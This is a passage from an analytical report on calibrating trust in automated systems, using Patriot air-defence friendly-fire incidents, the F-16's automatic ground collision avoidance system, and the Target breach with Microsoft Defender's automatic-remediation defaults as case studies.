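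This sequence rests on Hawley's account, and he has dated the standby practice inconsistently. In his 2011 article for Armed Forces Journal, *Not by widgets alone*, he wrote that it became standard in some units after both shootdowns. His 2017 version is more detailed and better explains the director's order, but that explanation would be wrong if the batteries involved had not yet adopted the practice.

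### What a successful interception is evidence of

US Patriot units made eleven engagements during the invasion. Nine were successful shots at ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft, the Tornado and the F/A-18.

This pattern shows that people had misread Patriot's record. The successes of 1991, so far as they were real, showed that Patriot could detect, track and reach a Scud. They were little evidence of whether its software could tell a friendly aircraft from a missile, which is a separate ability. A system that labelled every object in the sky a ballistic missile would recognise every Scud, and its record against Scuds would not show that it also misidentified every friendly aircraft.

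To judge how well the software recognized friendly aircraft, the Army needed a record of how it had classified them, including those it had classified correctly and nobody had fired at. The Army had some evidence from misclassifications during tests and the near misses of 1991. But interceptions probably shaped its confidence more, because they made the news, while near misses left no wreckage.

Even the evidence about missiles was more limited than it seemed. In 2003 the Patriots faced no Scuds, as Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information pointed out in a report covered in *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003). The missiles they shot down were slower and easier to hit than Scuds, and the Patriots had trouble with Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles.

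Two of the eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft, and this rate of 18 per cent became the standard summary of what had gone wrong. The Army called it unacceptable, but it is a very weak measurement. Even if the engagements were independent trials, two errors in eleven would be compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. They were not independent, since the crews shared the same software, doctrine and training, and some units changed their procedures between the two losses. Ding also counts the F-16 incident, which makes the rate three in twelve, or 25 per cent.

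The 18 per cent figure is also a rate per shot, so it depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had launched ninety missiles and the Patriots had hit them all, the same two losses would have come to about 2 per cent, even though the software handled aircraft no better. A pilot would care more about the rate per flight. Suppose the batteries had tracked 10,000 friendly flights and shot down two. That rate, one loss in 5,000 flights, is far lower than 18 per cent, but an air force flying 1,000 sorties a day would still lose an aircraft to its own side every five days.

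The same mistake weakened a seemingly sensible limit on autonomy. When the F/A-18 was lost, the batteries were in an automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which was meant to let the software act alone only against targets that required a fast response. But the software also classified the tracks, so the limit was only as reliable as the software's ability to recognise ballistic missiles.

### Weapon Safe and the training it required

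After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missile engagements are often over too quickly to get approval, so Hawley considers that the decision took Patriot out of the fight. Within two weeks, the batteries had gone from having too much autonomy, given their record with aircraft, to having too little for missile defence. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so nobody found out how much the restriction would have weakened missile defence. It was still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

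The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's performance in the 2003 war a "substantial success", according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. But SpaceNews reported that the board also concluded the systems had been given too much autonomy. The board noted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic protocol, but in 2003 the batteries had met few missiles and many friendly aircraft. It recommended moving towards a "man-in-the-loop" approach and training crews on confusing scenarios with unexpected events.

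The Army then added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. *Not by widgets alone* describes it as having the same operational effect as keeping launchers on standby, without the drawback. Operators can now prepare a launcher without also giving it permission to fire. Crews had improvised a crude version of this control during a war, and the developers built a proper one after seeing why crews needed it. Three deaths prompted this joint development, which is the kind the NATO workshop later recommended.

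Hawley's team was mildly surprised to find that better controls did not reduce the need for training. Each design change altered how units used the system, which changed their tactics and procedures and therefore what operators had to learn. Weapon Safe, for example, requests the operator's consent, but the officer who fired at the Tornado would probably have given it. The request is useful only if the operator knows when to refuse, which requires knowing how the software confuses tracks, what a false track looks like and how to check it in the seconds available.

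*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) describes what such training would involve. The Army taught air battles much as it taught crews to set up their equipment, as a sequence of tasks with a standard for each. Trainees could pass every task and still not know how to fight the battle as a whole. Hawley and his co-authors wanted "deliberate practice", in which trainees work through carefully designed scenarios while an expert immediately tells them what they did well or badly, and why. They cite estimates that it takes 5,000 to 10,000 hours of practice to become an expert at a complex job, and even 5,000 hours is more than two years of full-time work. They also warn against simply adding the incidents of 2003 to the scenarios, since the next war will bring different surprises. Operators must learn to doubt the system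 without rejecting everything it reports, which could be just as dangerous in a missile attack.

Little had changed by the time of an operational test in 2006. The Army had prepared new Patriot software to correct the faults of 2003, and was trying out a larger command centre that would take over firing decisions because it thought two people in a van were no longer enough. Hawley's team watched the test unit complete its scheduled training events without reaching the required performance. During the test, friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq were still far too frequent. Army evaluators concluded that the new software demanded more from operators than the Army's training standard provided. According to Hawley's 2007 report, those requesting the software's release mostly ignored the human problems and said that all was well.

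Hawley's laboratory and the air-defence school then demonstrated deliberate practice with soldiers from an operational Patriot unit. The results were good, and units gained the option of buying the extra training equipment. There was little follow-up on the teaching method, which Hawley's team had considered the most important part but which is much harder to buy than equipment. Personnel rules also moved soldiers to new posts before they had time to become experts.

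Hawley credits the Army with having accepted by 2017 that the system could be wrong, added oversight of firing decisions and taught operators to question the software's classifications. But training was not much longer than before, and incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

Recent friendly-fire losses are weaker evidence about automation than they may seem. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea that had been mistaken for a Houthi missile, and on 1 March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15s. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) appeared four days after the Kuwaiti incident, while an investigation was pending. It reports a general view that a Patriot was responsible, but also anonymous claims that a Kuwaiti fighter jet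 was. If it was a jet, the Kuwaiti losses are not evidence about Patriot. The Red Sea case resembles the Tornado's, but the misidentification alone does not show whether the crew or the ship's software made the error.

### Who could have prevented the shootdowns

An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. It found that the evidence available after the launch was enough to justify aborting the missile. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, since the board knew which evidence mattered and the director had only seconds to find it. In his view, the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do.

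As well as blaming the director, the board criticised the Army's "fascination with and blind faith in technology" and its reliance on rote drills, and said Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. If the Army had taught its crews to trust the software and never taught them how it failed, reprimanding one officer for trusting it would do little to prevent the next accident.

Hawley traces the cause to two habits. Designers left operators with the tasks they could not automate, a practice Bainbridge had criticised, and did not test whether people could do them. Crews then relied too much on the automation, and their training encouraged this automation bias. The Army was supposed to keep "positive human control" over such weapons, but Hawley says that nobody clearly defined the term, and that in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the console. He argues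 that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is effectively a fully automated system.

Hawley's 1992 warning gives this diagnosis some weight. By his account, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. But he writes that human-factors researchers, while good at foreseeing the kinds of error a system will produce, are very poor at foreseeing when or how often those errors will occur. A commander who fully believed the paper in 1992 still could not have known how often automatic mode would lead to the loss of an aircraft.

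Ding looks further back, to how the Pentagon buys software. Under the waterfall model, officials fix the requirements first, contractors design and build to them, and users try the product near the end, when changing it is slow and expensive. Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, worked this way. Ding argues the process produces confusing interfaces, hides problems users would have spotted, and leaves known problems in place because it is too late to correct them.

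His clearest example of a bad interface is the Aegis combat system on the US cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them when it was climbing. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on ships with earlier systems, had argued in the 1970s for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The developers left it out, so operators had to work this out during combat by comparing altitude readings taken at different times.

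Ding's explanation fits Patriot's software better than its training. Testers had found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and the purchasing process helps to explain why nobody corrected this before the Tornado was lost. It does not explain why the Army failed to tell the crews, since a warning in a training manual doesn't require new code.

Ding and Hawley also disagree about how much the risk would have fallen with better crews. Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced it substantially, because they had so little time and information for overruling the software. This argument is convincing for the Tornado if the crew had ten seconds, but less so if they had a minute. It is weaker for the F/A-18. Ding concedes that the false track was hard to foresee, but even without recognising it as false, the tactical director needed only to know that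 a ready launcher would fire by itself, which either training or a better display could have made clear.

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems and examined accidents involving four of them. They argue that decades of upgrades have reduced operators to a role that is very small but impossibly difficult, and that armed forces have come to treat this as normal without ever openly deciding to. They say human control has become "meaningless" in some situations because the person nominally in control cannot weigh the decision.

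Patriot's history supports much of this, but the erosion was less steady than that account suggests. The system had an automatic mode from the start, and crews began using it against missiles in 1991, for a good reason. The conditions that had made the mode tolerable then disappeared gradually, including caution, experienced crews and the awareness that the software could be wrong. After 2003 the Army and Air Force took autonomy away again, so its growth was evidently reversible.

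Bode and Watts want international law to require that operators understand how a system selects targets and what its weaknesses are, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question the system's decisions. Operators can largely acquire the knowledge for the first two requirements in advance, but questioning a decision takes time, which they may not have when a ballistic missile is approaching. Despite his criticism, Hawley still favours a high level of automation against a mass missile attack, because operators who insisted on checking every shot would be overwhelmed.

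## Automatic collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software that takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and then gives control back. It protects against terrain rather than attackers. Like Patriot's automatic mode, it acts unless a person stops it, but it does only this, and only in the last moments before a crash. US Air Force researchers questioned pilots about it over three years of its early service, leaving an unusually good record of how their trust changed.

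### From warning the pilot to taking over

Controlled flight into terrain is a crash in which a working aircraft hits the ground because its pilot did not notice the danger or could not avoid it in time. The pilot may have lost track of which way is up or passed out in a hard turn. Around the time Auto GCAS finished its development tests, Air Force Materiel Command reported that 87 F-16s and 69 lives had been lost in such crashes since 1979. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to these crashes.

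Earlier systems only warned the pilot, and *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains why this was not enough. Warning systems are prone to false alarms, which can make pilots distrust them. A pilot who has passed out cannot respond to a warning, and one who does respond may misread it or fly the wrong escape manoeuvre.

Engineers were working on an automatic collision avoidance system by 1983, but F-16 squadrons did not get one until September 2014. Accounts differ on who resisted it. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators, describes fierce resistance from pilots. In Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight*, Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer who helped develop the system, recalls that pilots supported it. He says they reasoned that anyone with a split second left to react has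 already misunderstood the situation, so "Take me out of the loop." Flight-control specialists and senior officials, he says, were harder to persuade. Skoog advocated for the system, so he may remember its supporters best. The pilots he consulted may also have differed from those in ordinary squadrons.

The development tests ended in 2010. The tests covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which trains and equips the Air Force's fighter units. By 2016 the Air Force had installed the software on more than 600 F-16s.

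### How the software chooses the moment

The software keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began immediately. As long as that path clears the ground, the software can delay the recovery.

*GCAS details*, the FAA VAIL Project's documentation for an open-source civil version, describes the calculation. The predicted path is a series of points, each with a position, an altitude and an estimate of how far off the position could be. For each point, the software searches a terrain database for the highest ground within that margin of error. It then adds a buffer for errors in the satellite position, flight model and terrain data, and for the height lost before the aircraft responds. If the predicted path drops below the ground height plus the buffer, a recovery is needed.

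Suppose the buffer is 200 feet and an aircraft is diving towards a ridge 5,000 feet above sea level. If a recovery begun now would bottom out at 5,300 feet, the software does nothing, however steep the dive. A moment later, the pilot still hasn't pulled up, and a recovery would bottom out at 5,190 feet. The software takes over because that is only 190 feet above the ridge.

The F-16's system has a single recovery manoeuvre. It rolls the aircraft until the wings are level, pulls up at 5 g, and returns control to the pilot when the danger has passed. Many civil aircraft climb less well but can turn tightly, so the civil version also predicts a climbing turn to each side. It waits until the last of its three escape routes is about to close, then flies that one.

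Before taking control, the civil version checks itself for faults. If it cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, it does nothing, because a mistaken recovery could fly a safe aircraft into the ground. It also does nothing if the aircraft is coming in to land.

### Why preventing crashes came third

Lyons and his co-authors list three design principles for Auto GCAS in order of priority: "do no harm", "do not impede" and "avoid collision". LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) keep the same order but word the last two as "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". Their study for the Federal Aviation Administration, *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, is about bringing the system to small civil aircraft.

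Preventing crashes comes last among Auto GCAS's priorities because pilots can switch the system off, and it protects nobody when it is off. LeClair and his co-authors note that pilots of civil aircraft often ignore or disable collision warnings that trigger too easily. Suppose one version of the system prevents every crash when on, but interrupts so many normal flights that pilots leave it off half the time. Another prevents 98 per cent of crashes when on, and pilots leave it on for 95 per cent of their flying. If crashes are equally likely with the system on or off, the first version prevents 50 per cent of them and the second about 93 per cent.

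An unneeded recovery can also be dangerous. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* points out that it could distract or disorient a pilot who had been in full control. The project's software therefore does nothing when it cannot establish that acting would help. This default is reasonable in an aircraft because a competent pilot is nearly always flying it safely. By contrast, the NATO group's cyber-defence agent acts on its own judgement when command does not answer, since malware may spread while it waits.

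To learn what pilots would regard as interference, the developers had test pilots fly towards terrain and pull up by hand at their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Earlier efforts had measured the limit as a height above the ground, but the Auto GCAS team measured it in time, because 500 feet may be comfortable in level flight and fatal in a steep dive.

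The result was a "nuisance budget", the time between when a pilot would no longer object to an automatic recovery and the last point at which a recovery could still clear the ground. If pilots always pull up at least two seconds before that last point, software that acts three seconds before it will interrupt pilots who are in control, but software that waits until one second before it rarely will. The developers accepted that a later recovery leaves less room for error, and designed the system to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past.

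### Display, override and off switch

As an F-16 nears the point where Auto GCAS would act, two chevrons move towards each other on the pilot's head-up display, a transparent screen in the line of sight. The chevrons intersect when a collision is close. A pilot who sees them closing can pull up before the software does.

A pilot has no time to assess a recovery while it is happening, so the useful information has to come beforehand. Pilots can also recognise the manoeuvre at once, because they learn the same wings-level pull-up in training. Defence Blog reports that the pilot can override the system, and Lyons and his co-authors say that pilots can turn it on or off during operations. The pilot is therefore formally on the loop, but the developers built the system for pilots who have lost consciousness and are out of the loop.

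After 2014, training and habits changed more than the system's authority did. Auto GCAS could take full control from its first day in squadron service, so the Air Force had little authority left to add. Instructors had student pilots practise with a related function that starts a recovery when the pilot asks for it, which let them feel the manoeuvre without nearly crashing. Engineers also used pilots' reports to improve the system. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes small adjustments made earlier, during testing, to the predicted paths, recoveries, altitude buffers and pilot interface. They were meant to widen protection and reduce unneeded activations.

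The Air Force began fielding Auto GCAS on the F-35 in 2019. Host reports in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* that this version prompts the pilot to act and takes control only if there is no response. This may be a more cautious division of authority than the F-16's, or it may describe a warning like the F-16's chevrons, which also give the pilot a chance to act first. AFRL has been working on a larger change, a combined system that would also prevent collisions between aircraft. Unlike terrain, another aircraft can move, so the software would have to predict the movements of both aircraft.

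### What test pilots thought

Researchers began studying trust in Auto GCAS before squadrons received it. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes a project from 2012 to 2014 led by Nhut Ho, an engineering professor at California State University, Northridge. His team asked engineers, managers and pilots how their trust had developed.

Lyons and his co-authors report on one part of the project, in which test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base completed an online survey and 15 gave interviews of 20 to 60 minutes. The researchers looked for common themes in the transcripts. The strongest reason for trust was that the system did not activate when it wasn't needed. Pilots also mentioned its reliability in tests, the chevrons and the familiar manoeuvre.

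These pilots knew the system far better than a squadron pilot would, and some of the people studying it, including co-author Skoog, had also helped to build or test it. In a companion study of the engineers, Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) credited the system's success partly to the close fit between the cultures of engineers and test pilots. Squadron pilots had not been part of that working relationship. Lyons (2015), in *Human-Machine Trust Research*, said that nobody yet knew much about whether they would accept the system, and listed rumours and bad experiences with earlier systems among the concerns.

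### Three years in the squadrons

From 2015 to 2018, researchers surveyed and interviewed pilots at F-16 units. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises the results, which cover about 500 pilots.

| Year of study | Survey responses | Interviews | Trust in Auto GCAS | Pilots who had experienced an activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
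| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about Auto GCAS. Many were confused by it, and early errors added to the uncertainty. Some units flew with it off, while others turned it off for formation flights or when pilots flew close to inspect each other's aircraft for battle damage. Pilots' trust varied with how well they thought the system performed, what benefits they saw in it and how close to perfect they expected automation to be. The chevrons were popular from the start because they made the system predictable.

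Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, analysed the first year's interviews and concluded that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. Many kept a healthy scepticism, and they tended to blame faults on hardware. This helped the software's reputation, which is fair if a faulty sensor was the cause and someone replaced it. But avoiding a crash depends on the sensors as much as the software, so calibrated trust has to cover both. Pilots also said an activation did not harm their own reputation. If it had, they would have had a reason to switch the system off or keep quiet about what happened.

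Trust rose in the second year, mainly because of the system's performance. The turning point was a video of Auto GCAS saving a student from an allied country who had passed out under high g-forces. Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the student later met the system's testers. But pilots were also growing concerned about a new kind of unneeded activation.

By the third year, the system was part of the pilots' curriculum and a fix for the unneeded activations was on its way. Lyons says pilots understood these activations, could predict them and could do something about them. This is probably why trust kept rising even though the problem remained, since pilots can tolerate a predictable error more easily than a rarer one that surprises them.

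About two-thirds of pilots had still never experienced an activation, so most of them must have based their trust in the system on other people's experience. The videos made that possible, but they showed only that Auto GCAS could save someone. Pilots' own flights gave them evidence about interruptions, since each low-level flight without one was a sign that the system did not interrupt pilots needlessly. The Army had much less evidence of this kind about Patriot.

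How much trust rose is uncertain. Lyons describes trust levels in words rather than scores, and the number of survey responses fell by almost half between the first and third years. Pilots who disliked the system may have been less likely to respond. Even so, the survey and interview results agree with changes in training that nobody would have made if most pilots had kept the system off.

### Signs of over-reliance

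Very high trust may be poorly calibrated. Lyons and his co-authors warned in 2015 that pilots who expected Auto GCAS to save them every time might fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool. They also worried that the chevrons, which show how close the ground is, could help pilots fly closer to it. Ho and his co-authors then found in the first year of interviews that the chevrons could change how pilots flew in operations.

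By the third year, pilots were using the chevrons in training and operations for strafing (diving at a ground target and firing the gun). Lyons lists this as one sign that pilots had accepted the system. The chevrons could make strafing safer, because a pilot concentrating on a target now has a warning in view. But the developers assumed that pilots would fly as they did before Auto GCAS, and based their 98 per cent estimate on crashes from that period. If pilots begin to treat the chevrons as the signal to pull up, they will use up margin that the designers meant for emergencies, and the estimate will no longer apply to them. None of these studies reports a crash caused in this way.

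The Air Force could check for this by comparing how low and how steeply pilots flew before and after they got the chevrons. Surveys would work less well, because pilots may not notice gradual changes in their own habits.

### Aircraft and pilots saved

The latest official count, on the AFRL page, is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Defence Blog quotes the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, as counting 9 F-16s and 10 pilots, which is probably an older figure. The system was still in use when Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) showed a technician servicing its components at a base in New Mexico.

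A save is stronger evidence than a successful Patriot interception in one respect. The software waits until a recovery will only just clear the ground, so an aircraft whose pilot does nothing will almost certainly crash. A conscious pilot might still have pulled up a fraction of a second later, but a pilot who had passed out is very unlikely to have done so.

The FAA VAIL Project says that F-16s had no crashes of this type in more than eight years after the system was installed. The Materiel Command's figures suggest an earlier average of almost three a year, which would mean more than twenty crashes in eight years. The number of confirmed saves is about half that, so other changes may also have reduced crashes. The earlier average is a rough guide, because the size of the F-16 fleet and how the Air Force used it changed over the decades. The VAIL Project also develops such systems, so it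 has an interest in their success.

### What a cyber-defence agent lacks

Trust in Auto GCAS was easier to calibrate because its task was narrow, the hazard stays the same and everyone could see its successes. The owners of a cyber-defence agent can also choose to give it a narrow task. The hospital could restrict its agent to isolating reception computers, just as the F-16's designers restricted Auto GCAS to a single manoeuvre. But isolating a computer would still be less safe than a pull-up, because it may interrupt work for hours, whereas climbing for a few seconds is harmless almost everywhere and the pilot can then carry on.

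Terrain doesn't adapt to a collision avoidance system, so a recovery that worked last year will work again if the aircraft and the map are the same. The agent cannot rely on a hazard that stable, because attackers change their methods. They may also study what triggers the agent and imitate it, so that the agent itself disconnects a healthy machine. A long record of success against last year's malware would then be weak evidence that the agent will be reliable against new attacks.

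Another difference is that the F-16's software can calculate the last moment to act from the aircraft's speed, weight and position and the height of the ground, whereas an analyst can rarely say when a network infection will become impossible to contain. Some attacks do their damage as soon as they begin, for example by copying patients' records. An agent that waited to avoid interrupting people might therefore wait too long. Its owners could still measure a nuisance budget by asking each ward how many minutes of unnecessary isolation it could tolerate, but they would not know how much protection they were giving up to stay within it.

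Success is also harder to see. When the agent isolates a machine and nothing further happens, it may have stopped an attack or cut off a harmless program, and someone has to examine the machine to find out which. Mistakes can be equally hard to see. If Auto GCAS pulls up needlessly, the pilot feels it at once, and if it fails to pull up, the crash is obvious. But malware that the agent overlooks may remain on the network for months, making the agent's record look better than it is during that time.

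## Automatic malware removal at Target and afterwards

In late 2013, attackers stole card numbers from Target, one of the largest retailers in the United States. Target's new security software found some of the attackers' malware two days before the stolen data began to leave the network. The software could delete malware automatically, but Target's security team had reportedly turned that function off, and nobody stopped the theft. Seven years later, Microsoft began making automatic removal the default in its product for protecting organisations' computers.

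### The breach

The dates below come from the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). The committee's staff compiled it from press reports and outside analyses before Target had finished its own investigation. Their account of the alerts comes largely from Bloomberg Businessweek, which relied mostly on unnamed sources.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
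| 12 November 2013 | Attackers enter the network, reportedly with credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor |
| 15–28 November | They install card-stealing malware on a small number of cash registers |
| About 28 November | Target's Symantec antivirus software detects malicious behaviour on a server |
| 30 November | Most registers now carry the malware. The attackers install a second program on the server to send the stolen data out, and a detection tool made by FireEye raises alerts |
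| 2–3 December | Data begins to leave. The attackers update the second program twice around midnight, and FireEye raises more alerts |
| 12 December | The US Justice Department warns Target |
| 15 December | Target confirms the breach and removes most of the malware |
| 19 December | Target tells the public |

The malware on the registers copied card data from their memory before the data went to the payment processor. A second program sent the copied data out only between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably to hide it among the day's business traffic. FireEye's alerts were about this program.

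The attackers took the details of 40 million payment cards, as well as personal information, such as names and email addresses, on up to 70 million customers. The widely quoted total of 110 million adds these figures together, which counts some people twice. Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, estimated the overlap at 12 million or more in testimony printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2015). The breach therefore affected at most about 98 million people.

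### How the alerts travelled

Target had installed the $1.6 million FireEye tool earlier that year. The Star Tribune, drawing on Bloomberg's report, reported that the alerts of 30 November went first to a Target security team in Bangalore, which notified the company's SOC in Minneapolis. The handover therefore seems to have worked.

Target acknowledged in a statement that its staff had seen and evaluated some of the attackers' activity and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up", according to *Target declined to act on early alerts of cyber breach*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. If that is accurate, the staff misjudged what they saw.

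The alert was of little help because it labelled the threat with a generic name, "malware.binary". Two security specialists who knew FireEye's products, Shane Shook and John Strand, told Reuters that such alerts came with little information and that Target probably received hundreds a day. The attackers had also disguised the program as a legitimate BMC Software product, so its name may have looked harmless.

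FireEye's tool had reportedly worked out the addresses of the outside servers that would receive the data. An alert that began with those addresses would have been harder to dismiss than one that began with "malware.binary". Symantec's software had also flagged the same server as FireEye's tool about two days earlier, and a display that grouped alerts by machine would have shown that two separate products had flagged it.

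Accounts differ on how many alerts the SOC had to handle. Mulligan testified that Target logged more than a billion events a day, that software narrowed these to a few hundred for the SOC, and that SOC staff then opened dozens of cases. A former employee told the Star Tribune that the SOC saw between 10,000 and 50,000 alerts a day. They may have been counting at different stages. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, 300 alerts would occupy six or seven analysts for a full shift, while 10,000 would occupy more than 200. At the higher figure, alerts have to be sorted before people see them, and some SOCs now use language models to do this.

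Responsibility for data security was also divided. Mulligan told the committee that several teams worked on it and reported to different executives. An analyst with doubts about an alert may therefore have had no obvious person to raise them with.

The department store Neiman Marcus had the same problem. Its staff dismissed almost 60,000 alarms during a breach because they took them for false positives, as the blogger Dissent (2014) recalled in *Target ignored its own warning system*.

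### Two readings of alert-only mode

Target reportedly chose to leave automatic deletion off. Shook and Strand said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same, because the function was known for mistaking harmless data for malware and could halt email and web traffic. A retailer would have particular reason to fear such an interruption in late November, at the start of the Christmas shopping season.

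The tool was also new. Jeff Hall, a security consultant, told the Star Tribune that Target's team probably did not trust it yet because they were still tuning it. The former employee thought the company would need another two years to learn to use it well. Whether the team trusted the tool too little depends on how often it was wrong on Target's network, and that error rate is not public.

Alert-only mode is a sensible way to find that out, and the hospital's agent began in a similar mode. But the owner learns from an alert only if someone investigates it and records the result. If a tool produces more alerts than the staff can check, most of them add nothing to its track record, and the owner may never have enough evidence to end the trial.

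The second reading, less favourable to Target, is that it limited the software's autonomy without giving its staff a dependable way to remove malware themselves. Alert-only mode leaves stopping an attack entirely to people, so it needs a better interface than automatic deletion does. The important alert has to stand out from the others and reach someone with the authority and time to act on it.

Mark Lanterman, a computer forensics specialist, told the Star Tribune that the breach was "a human failure" if Bloomberg's account was accurate. Staff did misjudge the alerts, but the alerts were vaguely labelled and the queue was long. The staff also had two days between the first FireEye alerts and the first known transfer of data, far longer than a Patriot crew or the hospital's analyst would have. Two days should be enough to examine one server if someone knows which one to examine, so Target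 is weak evidence that people are too slow to supervise malware removal.

Target could also use different settings in different parts of its network. Cash registers run a small, stable set of programs, so software is less likely to remove something useful from them than from an office computer. After the breach, Target sped up the installation of whitelisting, which blocks every program not on an approved list, on its registers. This gave software more autonomy in a part of the network where it was unlikely to make a serious mistake.

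### Would deletion have stopped the theft?

The Senate Commerce Committee staff wrote that Target "could have potentially blocked" the second program by letting FireEye's tool delete it or by following up on the alerts. The tool reportedly detected every version the attackers installed. Deleting the first versions on 30 November might have kept the data inside the network.

However, the attackers had been in the network for 18 days by then, and they updated the program twice over the next few days. Deletion might have prompted them to try a version that FireEye could not recognise, or to use another server. Deletion alone would not have blocked their access to the network, and removing the second program would have left the malware on the registers. The most likely benefit was time, because each new attempt would have given Target another chance to notice the attack.

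Investigating the alert could have achieved more than automatically deleting the malware. An analyst who examined the server might have found the stolen data and traced it to the registers. Automatic deletion might also have made the problem look solved. The best response was probably to remove the malware at once and have someone find out how it got there.

Even the claim that automatic deletion was off has a narrow basis, since Bloomberg attributed it to two people who had audited FireEye's role after the breach. Mulligan told the committee only that Target was asking whether different judgements might have led to different outcomes.

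### From alerts to automatic removal

Security products can move from alerts to automatic action in stages. At first the software only reports what it finds. Later it prepares a response and waits for approval, and finally it responds by itself and lets people reverse the result. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, which protects an organisation's computers and servers, divides the middle stage into smaller steps. CIAOPS's *Defender for Endpoint remediation levels* (2022) lists the product's five settings.

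| Setting | What the software may do |
|---|---|
| No automated response | It takes no automatic action |
| Semi: approval for all folders | It proposes removals, but each needs approval |
| Semi: approval for non-temp folders | It removes threats from temporary folders and asks about the rest |
| Semi: approval for core folders | It asks only about threats in core folders, such as those of the operating system |
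| Full | It removes threats without asking |

The three middle settings use a file's location as a rough guide to how much harm removing it by mistake would do. Programs can usually recreate a temporary file, but a computer may not start without one of its system files. Location is a much poorer guide to how dangerous the malware is. A program hidden in a system folder could be stealing data while the request to remove it is pending.

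Administrators choose the setting for each device group, a set of machines they manage together, so the hospital could treat its reception computers and its infusion-pump server differently.

When Defender raises an alert, it investigates the affected machine automatically, examining its files, running processes and settings. It classifies what it finds as malicious, suspicious or clean and prepares an action against anything malicious. Under full automation, the action goes ahead at once. Otherwise, it may wait in a list called the Action Center. The list also shows completed actions, which the security team can undo there, according to Microsoft's *Manage automated investigations*.

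### What undo can and cannot repair

Being able to undo a removal changes the choice that FireEye's customers faced. Staff can restore a harmless file that software wrongly removed, but they can't undo the theft of 40 million card numbers. When mistaken removals are easy to reverse, an owner can therefore reasonably accept more of them in return for a faster response.

This works only if someone notices the mistake. Suppose the hospital's agent removes part of a program that prints blood-test labels. Staff on the ward see that the printer has stopped but have no reason to suspect the security software. The analyst needs to be able to search recent removals by machine and program to find the cause while the ward is still on the telephone, because restoring the file later will not recover the time the staff have lost.

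Undoing a removal also requires a machine that still starts, and the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 left many machines unable to. Defender lets staff reverse a removal on one device or across the whole organisation, so an analyst who wrongly decides that a file is safe could restore malware to every machine that had it.

Each justified undo adds a confirmed mistake to the software's track record. But a low number of undos does not prove the software is accurate, since users may have worked around the missing file or reinstalled the program without telling anyone. The hospital would still need to check a sample of the removals that nobody complained about.

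### Microsoft changes the default

When Microsoft introduced automated investigation, Defender required approval for every removal by default. Microsoft later made full automation the default for organisations that joined on or after 16 August 2020 and had not yet defined any device groups. On 17 January 2021, *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* (israelcohen, 2021), a post on Microsoft's blog, announced that existing customers who had signed up for preview features would move to full automation from 16 February. Customers could change the setting back, and the new default did not override automation levels they had already set for device groups.

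Microsoft's reasons were that detection had become more accurate, that the investigation system had improved, and that staff could now undo removals. It also reported thousands of cases in which customers using full automation had contained threats while customers on the old default remained at high risk because approvals took so long. Over the previous year, organisations using full automation had 40 per cent more "high-confidence malware samples" removed than those using lower levels of automation.

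These are the vendor's own figures, and they compare customers who may have differed in other ways. An organisation that chooses full automation may have newer computers, fewer old programs that a mistaken removal could break, or a more capable security team. It may also encounter more malware. If one company encounters 140 samples in a year and another 100, and both remove every sample, the first has removed 40 per cent more but is no better protected. The share of malware removed, and how long it stayed on the machines, would be more informative.

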